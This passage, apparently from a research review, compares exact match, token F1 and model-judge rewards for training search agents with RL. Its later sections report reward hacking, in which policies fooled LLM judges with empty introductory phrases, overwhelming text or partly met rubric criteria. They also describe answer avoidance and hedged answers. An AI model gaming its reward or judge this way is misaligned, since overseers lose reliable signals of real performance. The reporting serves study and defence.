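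RLOO preserves the gaps between rewards and would favour the hedge. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise attributes the change in GRPO's objective to the division by the standard deviation, not to its baseline. The effect is easiest to see in groups of two, where the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

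The favoured answer also depends on the other answers in the group. With one rollout each of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris Lyon", the average advantages under F1 are about +0.11, −0.37 and +0.27, so the update favours the hedge, "Paris Lyon", most. As the policy samples "Lyon" less often, more groups contain only the other two answers, and those groups favour "Paris". *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the general problem that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the advantages in a way that depends on the current policy.

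IoU loses some of its protection against hedging for the same reason. Suppose three cities have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Naming only the most likely city has an expected IoU of 0.4, while naming all three always scores 0.33. But in groups that contain only these two answers, the list of three scores higher 60% of the time, so GRPO favours it. Naming the two most likely cities beats naming all three 70% of the time, and naming one beats naming two more often than it loses. Each answer is therefore favoured over one of the others, and none is best overall under either IoU or F1.

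All these calculations assume that the policy sometimes writes the hedge. If it never does, no reward can reinforce the hedge, and a policy trained with F1 may keep giving single answers because it started that way. A policy can also learn behaviour that the reward does not favour. Under plain F1, giving no answer is never better than guessing, yet Xu and colleagues' policies learned to avoid answering.

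## Exact match or token F1 for training search agents

Three groups have compared exact match and token F1 as rewards for training search agents, keeping the rest of the training the same. F1 did better in two comparisons and worse in the third. In the two larger studies, agents trained with the worse-performing reward also failed to answer more often, so missing answers may explain much of the difference.

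The earliest comparison is a small one by Song and colleagues from March 2025. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters, F1 gave better results than exact match or containment match. According to Jayadas and colleagues, this comparison used only one seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the questions. Without runs on other seeds to show how much the results depend on chance, some or all of F1's lead could be luck.

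Song and colleagues' usual recipe also subtracts 2 from the reward when the output is badly formatted. If they kept this penalty in all three runs, it discouraged missing answers under exact match as well as F1. Neither of the later studies added such a penalty to exact match.

### F1 with and without penalties

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. They trained with PPO for 600 steps and compared three rewards: exact match, F1 alone, and F1 plus their two penalties, for not searching and for not answering. The table gives each policy's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks.

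| Training reward | Exact match, 3B | Token F1, 3B | Exact match, 7B | Token F1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 0.288 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.525 |

Policies trained with F1 alone scored lowest overall even on token F1, the metric this reward was supposed to raise, although at 3B the gap was only 0.002. F1 alone did beat exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The 7B policy scored 0.392 there after training with F1 alone and 0.360 after training with exact match.

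Training with F1 was stable for the first 250 steps. Answers were about 18% longer on average than under exact match, probably because an extra word reduces the reward under F1 but eliminates it under exact match. Later, the training score dropped sharply at both model sizes. The share of rollouts with an answer fell at the same time, while accuracy on answered questions stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues call this *answer avoidance*, and the penalties stopped it.

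Their results show that F1 with penalties can beat exact match without penalties, but no run used exact match with the same two penalties, so they don't show that F1 is the better reward when both have them. No run used only one of the penalties either, so the penalty for not searching may account for some of the improvement.

At 7B, F1 with penalties leads exact match by only 0.007. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. With exact match as the reward, the average rose from 0.403 to 0.422 when Xu and colleagues replaced a prompt that requires written reasoning after every search with one that lets the model search or answer directly.

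Their experiments with other algorithms allow a second comparison. They trained both sizes using REINFORCE, once with exact match and once with F1 plus penalties. The reported averages at 7B are 0.437 and 0.442, but the two figures aren't calculated in the same way. The 0.437 is the midpoint between the average of three benchmarks whose questions need one fact and the average of four whose questions need several. The 0.442 is the plain average of all seven, which for the exact-match policy would be 0.425. These are the leads of F1 with penalties over exact match, using plain averages throughout:

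| Algorithm | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| REINFORCE | 0.003 | 0.017 |

All four differences favour F1 with penalties, but the smaller model gains more with PPO and the larger one with REINFORCE. Chance variation of 0.01 or 0.02 would produce this sort of pattern.

### Three rewards on a small model

Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden University used GRPO to train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on questions from MuSiQue that require two to four linked facts. They compared exact match, F1 alone and F1 with a format floor of 0.1 as rewards, using three seeds for each. Runs with the same seed used the same question order, so the order can't explain differences between the rewards.

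Every ten steps, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, only one of which the model had trained on. To check their testing program, they tested published Search-R1 models with it and got averages within 2.5 percentage points of the published averages.

Their computing budget allowed 180 steps for one seed, 230 for another and 312 for the third. The main comparison therefore uses the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of each run, a little over half of one pass through the training questions. The scores are average exact match:

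| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The untrained model scored 0.092, so all nine runs improved on it substantially. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the table reports exact-match scores. It also had the lowest average token F1 and containment match. The floor made almost no difference to the average, and it helped with some seeds but not others.

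If the three rewards were equally good, exact match would come last with all three seeds one time in 27, or 3.7%. This calculation is appropriate only if the researchers singled out exact match before seeing the results. They built the study around it as the standard reward, but they hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose, and the floor had looked weakest in their pilot. The chance that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last with all three seeds is 11%.

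Longer training weakens the result. With seed 44, exact match rose from 0.249 to 0.318 by step 310, above F1 with a floor (0.309) but below F1 alone (0.352). The policy may just learn more slowly at first when trained with exact match.

The choice of checkpoints adds more uncertainty, because each score in the table is the highest of about 18 tests on the same questions. That score is partly luck, and a run with more variable scores is more likely to have a lucky peak. Exact match trailed F1 alone by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 percentage points with the three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap, from seed 44, clearly larger than the effect of picking the best checkpoint. By the end of the longer run, that gap had shrunk to 3.4 points.

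F1 also led the policy to search less and use fewer tokens. With seed 44 and F1 alone, the average rollout fell from 6.6 searches to 3.4, and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694. With exact match, it ended at 6.2 searches and 6,031 tokens, close to where it started. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher, so searching less didn't in itself make the policy more accurate.

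### Unfinished rollouts under exact match

Most of the exact-match policy's deficit seems to come from rollouts that never reached an answer. Jayadas and colleagues counted these rollouts on the four benchmarks whose questions need several facts, using the best checkpoint of each run. The table combines their counts with the benchmark scores, weighted by the number of questions in each benchmark. The last column gives a rough accuracy among finished rollouts, calculated by dividing the overall score by the share of rollouts that finished.

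| Training reward | No answer | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.8% | 25% | 32% |
| F1 alone | 12.7% | 27% | 31% |
| F1 with floor | 5.0% | 28% | 30% |

When the exact-match policy did answer, it was right at least as often as the others. This also held for rollouts that finished after exactly two searches, where it was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 alone and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. These comparisons probably favor the exact-match policy, because the questions it failed to finish were likely harder than average.

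The length limit helps explain why finishing was a problem. At the start of training, 62% to 68% of rollouts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. A rollout that reaches the limit without answering earns 0 under all three rewards, so the policy learns to finish only if finishing earns more. Exact match gives a positive reward only when the answer is completely right, which was true of fewer than 5% of early rollouts. F1 does so when the answer shares at least one word with the reference, and F1 with the floor does so for any well-formed answer. Unfinished rollouts were rarer after training when finished ones had earned a reward more often. By the end of the runs, about 1% of rollouts hit the limit under either F1 reward, compared with 10%, 14% and 36% in the three exact-match runs.

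Jayadas and colleagues favor the explanation that the policy learns nothing from GRPO groups in which every rollout earns 0. They couldn't test this directly, but exact match did produce the smallest gradients with every seed. The two explanations combine in a group that mixes wrong answers with unfinished rollouts, where exact match gives every rollout the same reward and the policy can't learn that finishing is better.

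### Answer avoidance under F1

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse of their F1 runs to missing and wrong answers receiving the same reward, which lets the policy stop answering and avoid complex reasoning. This explanation fits the Leiden results better than their own. Exact match also rewards missing and wrong answers equally, and it gives 0 to every partly correct answer. If equal rewards were the whole cause, exact match should have collapsed more readily than F1.

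The stable accuracy among answered questions also suggests that the policy was not avoiding risk. Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 questions right and then stops answering 50 of them. If it drops only questions it would have got wrong, it still gets 40 right, and its accuracy on the rest doubles to 80%. If it drops questions at random, it gets only about 20 right, and its accuracy stays at about 40%. The runs looked like the second case. The policy was giving up answers that would have earned a reward, so answer avoidance was a failure to maximise F1.

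Training also collapsed with exact match as the reward. Xu and colleagues saw this in PPO runs when the prompt required written reasoning, and often in GRPO runs even with the shorter prompt. Shortly before one of the PPO collapses, rollouts with more blocks of reasoning tended to receive higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43, compared with about zero in stable training). The policy then produced more and more of these blocks.

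One of their examples from after such a collapse concerns the publication date of the first Curious George book. The policy found a passage that gives 1941, then wrote "1941" in one reasoning block after another without ever submitting it. The gold answer was 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned 0 anyway. Xu and colleagues describe this state as answer avoidance too, but the rollout looks more like a loop than a decision to withhold an answer. If the F1 runs failed in a similar way, many of their missing answers may have come from rollouts that hit the length limit. In the Leiden runs, the share of rollouts without an answer tracked the share that hit that limit, with correlations of at least 0.98.

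Training with F1 without penalties doesn't always collapse. Sun and colleagues trained a 3B model from the same Qwen2.5 family with F1 alone, using PPO and the same two training datasets, and reported that the training worked. Their setup differed in other ways, such as using a second language model to imitate the search engine during training. The Leiden runs with F1 alone had no lasting collapse either. With seed 43, the test score fell steeply for a while between steps 130 and 190, but then reached its peak at step 210.

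Chance could also have played a part. Xu and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. If they trained each model size once with each reward, and two of the four runs would have collapsed under either reward, both collapses would fall on the F1 runs one time in six. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that it is still not known what predicts the collapse.

Xu and colleagues don't report the answer rate on the benchmarks, so it is also unclear how much of the gap at 7B comes from missing answers. If the F1 policy was as accurate as the exact-match policy whenever it answered, leaving about 7% of questions unanswered would have lowered its average from 0.422 to 0.391. But it may instead have answered nearly everything and been wrong more often.

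### Overlong answers in ZeroSearch

Sun and colleagues had a different reason for preferring F1. Their policy wrote very long answers when trained with a reward they call exact match, though they give no figures for this. In their main experiments, they used F1 for every reinforcement learning method, including their own version of Search-R1, so their reported scores don't show whether exact match or F1 works better.

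That early reward probably behaved like containment match, even though Sun and colleagues define exact match strictly in describing their final tests. This explanation is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that their exact-match policy gave shorter answers than their F1 policy.

Developers can check their reward function by scoring "Denver Broncos or Carolina Panthers" against the gold answer "Denver Broncos". If the score is 1 instead of 0, a policy can earn more by listing candidates.

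### Why the studies are hard to compare

The two larger studies differ in almost every respect apart from the rewards:

| | Xu and colleagues | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 and 7 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Rollouts per question | 1 | 5 |
| Training questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Training steps | 600 | 180 in the main comparison |
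| Total rollouts | about 307,000 | about 58,000 per run |
| Seeds | not stated | 3 |
| Checkpoint | not stated | best on the test questions |

The comparison by Song and colleagues is evidence against the idea that only small models need partial credit, because F1 did better than exact match there at 7B. Exact match can also work when accuracy is low at the start. A 3B model that Xu and colleagues prompted to search, without any training, averaged only 0.055, lower than the untrained Leiden model's 0.092, although the prompts differed. Training with exact match still brought a 3B model to 0.297.

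The algorithm may matter more than model size. Groups in which every rollout earns 0 are a problem for GRPO but not for PPO, which can still give a single wrong answer a negative advantage. But exact match can also work with GRPO. When Xu and colleagues trained their 3B model with GRPO, exact match and groups of five, it averaged about 0.32, more than with PPO. Their training questions were probably easier than MuSiQue's, which would have left fewer groups without a correct answer. They didn't train with F1 and GRPO, so their results don't show whether F1 would have done better.

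Group size is another possible cause. Jayadas and colleagues tried only groups of five, and they point out that larger groups might have fixed the problem without partial credit.

The Leiden runs may also have been too short to show answer avoidance. The F1 runs of Xu and colleagues were stable for 250 steps, or about 128,000 rollouts, while the longest Leiden run produced about 100,000. If the collapse depends on how many rollouts a policy has learned from, all the Leiden runs stopped before the point where it might have begun.

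A better experiment would train with exact match and F1, each with and without a penalty for missing answers, using both PPO and GRPO. Three seeds per combination would make 24 runs. Jayadas and colleagues paid $120 to $140 for the computing in one full pass through their training questions, so at their scale the 12 GRPO runs would cost about $1,500. The PPO runs would cost more because PPO uses a second network. The experiment should also use separate questions for choosing checkpoints and for the final test.

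### What to log during training

The average reward can rise without any gain in correct answers. With seed 44, Jayadas and colleagues recorded these peak values during training:

| Training reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| F1 alone | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest exact-match rate. Its reward was 0.358, compared with 0.314 for F1 alone. The floor for well-formed answers with no overlap could account for this whole difference, since it would add 0.044 if 44% of rollouts ended in such answers. On the test questions, this run's best score was also lower than those of the other two.

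Researchers should therefore log exact match alongside the reward in every training run, whichever reward the policy learns from. They should also measure it on questions outside the training set. Across all nine Leiden runs, the exact-match rate in training peaked between 20% and 22%, but the policies differed more widely on the test questions.

It also helps to split the exact-match rate into two factors:

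$$\text{exact match} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{accuracy among answered questions}.$$

With seed 42, adding the floor raised the answer rate on the test questions from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match only from 0.313 to 0.322. Accuracy among answered questions fell from about 35% to 33%. If the floor left the other answers unchanged, only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. Exact match alone would have looked like a small general improvement.

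The answer rate needs to count refusals separately from answers. A rollout that submits "I cannot answer" has an answer block, so a simple count treats it as answered. Under that count, a policy that refuses every question would appear to answer all of them.

Truncation rate, the share of rollouts that hit the length limit, helps to show why answers are missing. Answer length should cover only the text inside the answer block, because a policy can write longer answers while its rollouts as a whole get shorter. The table lists some combinations to look for:

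| Signs in the log | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate falls, truncation rises, accuracy among answered questions holds steady | Rollouts run out of space before the answer | Read some truncated rollouts and look for loops; try a higher limit |
| Answer rate falls, truncation stays low, accuracy among answered questions holds steady | The policy stops without answering, or breaks the answer format | Check the answer extraction, then add a small penalty for missing answers |
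| Answer rate falls, accuracy among answered questions rises, exact match holds steady | The policy skips questions that it would have got wrong | Decide whether the finished system should abstain on such questions |
| Answer rate holds steady, accuracy among answered questions falls | The answers themselves are getting worse | Read the searches and the passages they return |
| Answer length and reward rise, exact match doesn't | Padding or hedged answers | Read the longest answers that earn a high reward |
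| Reward rises, answer length and exact match don't | More partial matches, or more wrong answers that earn the floor | Count rewards of exactly 0.1 and compare F1 without the floor |

With GRPO, the log should also include the share of groups in which every rollout has the same reward. If this share is high while the exact-match rate is low, most questions give the policy no training signal, and larger groups, easier questions or partial credit could help. If the share is low and the policy still doesn't improve, the cause is probably something else. In the rollouts that Jayadas and colleagues read, the most common remaining error was failing to identify the person or thing that links one fact to the next, and none of the three rewards fixed it.

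## Where word overlap misjudges answers, and what a model judge changes

Exact match and token F1 both compare wording, so a training experiment that compares the two can't show how much harm their shared mistakes do. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the given answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can accept "1" for "one" and reject a date that is wrong by a day. It also makes mistakes, which are harder to predict than those of a formula. A *false acceptance* gives credit to a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* denies credit to a right one.

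### How closely the scores match human verdicts

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, including HotpotQA. They drew 200 questions to label by hand and discarded 39 because the gold answer was wrong. One of two authors then labelled each of the 1,288 answers to the remaining 161 questions as right or wrong. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

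| Scoring method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, counted as right from 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Changing the cut-off doesn't make F1 reliable. Its correlation was 0.45 at a cut-off of 0.3 and fell to 0.24 at 0.8.

These figures probably make F1 look worse than it would be in training, because the eight models often answered in whole sentences. On DROP, a dataset of mostly numerical questions, exact match marked 0.1% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers correct, while the Qwen judge marked 60.6% correct. A policy trained with F1 soon learns to write "2" instead of a sentence about two field goals, which removes many of these false rejections. Training with F1 doesn't remove wrong names and dates that share words with the gold answer, because F1 rewards them.

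Some of the labelled answers show where F1 and the judge go wrong. The F1 values follow the SQuAD rules.

| Gold answer | Given answer | F1 | Human | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made | 0 | Right | Right |
| stroke | Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke | 0.22 | Right | Right |
| actor | Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer | 0.22 | Wrong | Right |
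| professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician | hip hop artist | 0.40 | Wrong | Right |

The sentence about the stroke and the list of jobs have the same F1 but different human labels, and the judge accepted both. The judge was weak on questions about jobs, where its correlation was 0.35 over 72 answers, compared with 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names. The question in the third row asked which profession two people shared, so a long list of jobs is a kind of hedged answer. A policy trained with this judge might learn to list jobs, whereas F1 would penalize every extra one.

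Leaving the source passage out of the judge's prompt raised Qwen's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91, so a judge used as a reward may not need the passages that the agent retrieved.

*VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken factual questions in Telugu, found similar results. The correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for F1 and 0.86 for the best judge, a Gemini model. In one example, the gold answer named a broad region that cyclones affect, and the given answer listed the states within it. The given answer was correct and more detailed, but its F1 score was 0.

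A reward has to score single answers correctly, but overlap scores are more reliable for comparing whole systems, because many errors cancel out in an average. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests local knowledge, several overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human verdicts across systems on text questions. For single answers, model judges correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.8, and the other automatic scores did worse.

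Word matching can also rank systems differently than people do. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared word matching with human verdicts for five systems on two datasets. On one dataset, word matching ranked a system last, with a score of 50.7%, but people accepted 70.3% of its answers, which put it third. On the other dataset, the two rankings were identical.

Researchers had long known that word matching rejects right answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) judged answers from several models by hand and found that most exact-match failures were variations in form. *Tomayto, Tomahto* (2022) introduced BEM, a small model trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Ho and colleagues report that BEM's verdicts correlated better with human judgments than exact match or F1 did.

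### The mistakes judges make on ordinary answers

Model judges often err by being too strict when they grade answers from models that weren't trained to score well with them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on legal questions and found that the two agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge accepted a wrong answer in 0.9% of cases and rejected a right one in 10.8%, which amounts to about 15% of all the right answers. Some of the right answers it rejected were true but less specific than the gold answer.

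*LazyMem* (2026), which tests memory systems for agents, had three experts check every judge verdict on two benchmarks. On one benchmark, the experts overturned 294 of 3,768 verdicts, all but one of them false rejections. On the other, false rejections and false acceptances were roughly balanced. Some of the false acceptances came from keyword overlap, such as an answer that named the right thing but gave the wrong length of time, so a judge can share some of F1's weakness for matching words.

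In training, false rejections are usually less harmful than false acceptances. If the judge rejects 15% of right answers at random, right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones on average, and the policy learns more slowly. If the judge rejects a particular phrasing, the policy can learn another. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, which the policy can then learn to repeat. A judge with 90% agreement could be too strict or too lenient, so it helps to count the two errors separately.

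### A small audit

A developer can measure these errors on their own rollouts in a day or so, by labelling about 200 answers:

1. Take the final answers from a recent stretch of training and compute F1 with the same code as the reward.
2. Divide the answers into bands by F1 and draw a random sample from each. A simple random sample would contain few answers in the middle bands.
3. Label each answer right or wrong with the question, gold answer and source passage in view, but with the score hidden. Mark wrong gold answers separately.
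4. Have a second person label a quarter of them independently, to see how far people agree.
5. Scale the counts up to the size of each band.

Suppose the log holds 10,000 answers and the labels come out like this:

| F1 | Answers in the log | Labelled | Labelled right | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 80 | 8 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Above 0, below 0.5 | 1,200 | 40 | 16 | 480 | 720 |
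| 0.5 or more, below 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 18 | 450 | 550 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 40 | 39 | 1,755 | 45 |

About 33% of right answers (1,080 of an estimated 3,285) have an F1 below 0.5, and about 9% of wrong answers (595 of 6,715) have an F1 of at least 0.5. Without step 5, the 9% would be 19% (23 of 119), because the sample contains too many answers from the upper bands.

The largest band, answers with an F1 of 0, should get the most labels. Of the 80 labeled there, 8 were right, so the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 19%, or about 300 to 1,100 right answers in the log.

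The next step is to read the errors. If most of the right answers with low F1 differ only in number format or spelling, better normalisation or a longer list of gold answers may be enough. Sometimes the gold answer is malformed. Wan and colleagues found one that read "eddieredmayne", which gives the answer "Eddie Redmayne" an F1 of 0. If the wrong answers with high F1 are mostly wrong names and dates, the choice is between exact match and a judge.

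The same labels can test a candidate judge. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) did this on a similar scale. One author reviewed 127 answers, set aside 3 as too ambiguous, and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124. The researchers also wrote 200 test cases, half equivalent to the gold answer and half not, and the judge got 195 right. Written cases can include near misses that are rare in a small sample, such as a date off by one day or a relative with the same surname.

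An audit describes the policy that produced the answers, so it needs repeating later in training, especially on the highest-reward answers. By then the policy has had time to learn which answers score well.

### Replacing F1 with a cheap judge

Wan and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward trains a better agent. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and let it search Google and read web pages for up to ten turns. They trained the base agent with GRPO on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using token F1 as the reward. For comparison, they changed only the reward, to a right-or-wrong verdict from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and trained three independent runs.

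The agents answered 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with four attempts at each. A stronger and more expensive model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, decided which answers were right. The agents trained with the judge did substantially better than those trained with F1.

Wan and colleagues show this gain as a pair of curves and don't give a number for it. Their best agent scored 71.1%, compared with 61.4% for the base agent, but besides the judge it used RLOO instead of GRPO, a harder and cleaner set of training questions, and a test procedure that let it recover from formatting errors. The test procedure raised the score by 1.2 points, from 69.9% to 71.1%. The other 8.5 points came from the judge, RLOO and the new training questions together. Wan and colleagues report a benefit from each change, so the judge's share should be less than that.

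The judge gives no partial credit, so it loses the signal F1 provides in groups with no right answer. It still trained the better agents, which suggests that for this model the accuracy of the reward mattered more than partial credit. The judge also gives a signal in some groups where exact match wouldn't, because it accepts right answers that are worded differently. Wan and colleagues tried adding a small reward for well-formed wrong answers, similar to a format floor, and it made almost no difference.

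Partial credit can also come from the agent's reasoning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, used artificial questions built from a known chain of people, places and works. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned a fraction that depended on how many names from the chain appeared in the agent's reasoning. For example, if a question identified *Titanic* by its leading actor and asked for the director, an agent that answered wrongly could still earn something for identifying Leonardo DiCaprio. This reward beat a pass/fail reward in tests on 11 benchmarks, but it requires questions whose intermediate names are known.

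### Could the judges share a preference?

The training judge and the test judge are both Google Gemini models. If both accept the same kind of wrong answer, a policy that learned to produce it would score higher on the test without getting better at answering questions. A third Gemini model had also removed questions it flagged as faulty from the test set.

The two judges agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers (97.62%). Wan and colleagues reviewed the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the cheaper judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger judge in 13. The cheaper judge had accepted 4 wrong answers and rejected 11 right ones, while all 13 of the stronger judge's errors were rejections of right answers. This supports using the cheaper judge, but the check could not detect answers that both judges got wrong because it covered only the disagreements.

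They also inspected 100 randomly chosen verdicts of the test judge and report "strong agreement", but give no figure. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge's error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. They describe this check alongside the base agent, which learned from F1, so the check may not have covered answers from a policy that learned from a judge.

In another run, the training judge was GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, and the policy did about as well on the Gemini test. This is better evidence against a shared Gemini preference, because a gain that depended on quirks of Gemini should have shrunk. It doesn't rule out mistakes that most language models share. Human labels on a few hundred answers from both sets of agents would be stronger evidence.

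Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias, in which a judge favours answers from models in its own family, and found little sign of it when a gold answer was available. That bias would not explain the gain here anyway, because the policy was a Qwen model.

### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

All the agreement figures so far come from ordinary answers or brief checks. Training a policy can expose a flaw that a random sample would miss.

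The clearest warning comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare answers with a reference solution. The policy collapsed into writing short introductory phrases with no solution after them, and the judge consistently marked them as correct. The same model was the best judge in Ho and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.85 with human labels on ordinary short answers, although with a different prompt and different questions. Token F1 can't fail in this way, since an answer that shares no words with the gold answer always gets 0.

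In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied such failures in 36 training runs on mathematics problems, using a small policy and seven judges. Six of the judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) between 0.93 and 0.99 on the policy's answers, but policies still exploited a judge in 12 of the runs. In a direct comparison of two judges on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three of its runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

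Accuracy is a poor guide here because the exploits are rare at first. The untrained policy produced only 19 answers of the relevant kinds in 174,760 attempts, or about one in 9,200. A random sample of 200 would have about a 2% chance of containing one. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training data to study the problem. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The 12 runs therefore don't indicate how often exploitation happens in practice.

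The planted runs do show which flaw a policy exploits first. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 runs, whereas the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. For example, in a training step with 512 rollouts, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts half the time earns about five rewards. A pattern that appears in 0.1% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one reward every two steps.

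Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The same GRPO effect gives "Michelle Obama" a large advantage when every other answer in its group scores 0. On an easy problem, several rollouts are correct anyway, so a falsely accepted one scores little more than the group average.

Judges can also be too generous in less obvious ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to write longer answers to medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the policy's newly credited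 criteria all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger models beforehand | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% and 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The better judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Many of the grading errors gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. Questions with a single short gold answer leave less room for such errors, so the percentages probably don't carry over to search agents.

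Simple rules can block some exploits. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that a policy learned to submit increasingly complicated text that overwhelmed the judge, and that adding a style check stopped this. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, caps the judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. This word-overlap test could also cap the score of a correct "yes", so it suits longer answers better. Such rules cover only the flaws that someone has thought of. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern in four further runs, the policies exploited another.

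A judge also adds computation. Wan and colleagues used 512 rollouts per step for up to 320 steps, which could require about 164,000 verdicts in one run. *AgentTune* recommends keeping large judges for evaluation because calling one for every rollout slows training and adds little to the signal, though Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the gain can be worthwhile. Using exact match first and sending only the failures to the judge saves calls. Ho and colleagues got almost the same scores this way as when they sent every answer to the judge.

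### Scoring whole answers

Some questions have several right answers, and then a perfect judge of equivalence would still reject the ones missing from the answer key. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, extended the key before training and rewarded the policy for listing all the valid answers. Their score, AnsF1, is an F1 over whole answers instead of words. If the policy gives $p$ answers, the key has $r$, and $h$ answers in the key appear among the policy's, then

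$$\text{AnsF1} = \frac{2h}{p + r}.$$

An answer counts only if it exactly matches an entry in the key or one of its listed aliases. "Michelle Obama" therefore gets no credit for "Barack Obama". The reward is 0 for a badly formatted rollout, 0.1 for a well-formed one with no match, and otherwise

$$R = 1 - 0.4\,(1 - \text{AnsF1}).$$

One of their questions asks what the primary male hormone is derived from. The benchmark's answer is cholesterol, the original raw material, but androstenedione, the immediate precursor, is also defensible. With both in the key, some possible responses earn these rewards:

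| Answers given | Matches | AnsF1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| cholesterol, androstenedione | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cholesterol, androstenedione, estradiol | 2 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| cholesterol | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| cholesterol, estradiol | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| estradiol | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

To find the extra answers, Zhang and colleagues ran five existing search agents 16 times each on 49,938 training questions. A model removed answers that meant the same as the gold answer, and four other models checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the rest. An answer stayed if at least three of the four approved it. People agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 such answers. The procedure found alternatives for 19% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue. Because the judges run before training starts, the policy cannot exploit them, but any wrong answer they approved will earn a reward throughout training.

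The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% AnsF1 on four benchmarks whose questions need several facts. A model of the same size trained on the same questions with only the original answers scored 44.4%, and ReSearch-32B, a much larger agent, scored 46.2%. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 43.1% with the extra answers and 35.8% without.

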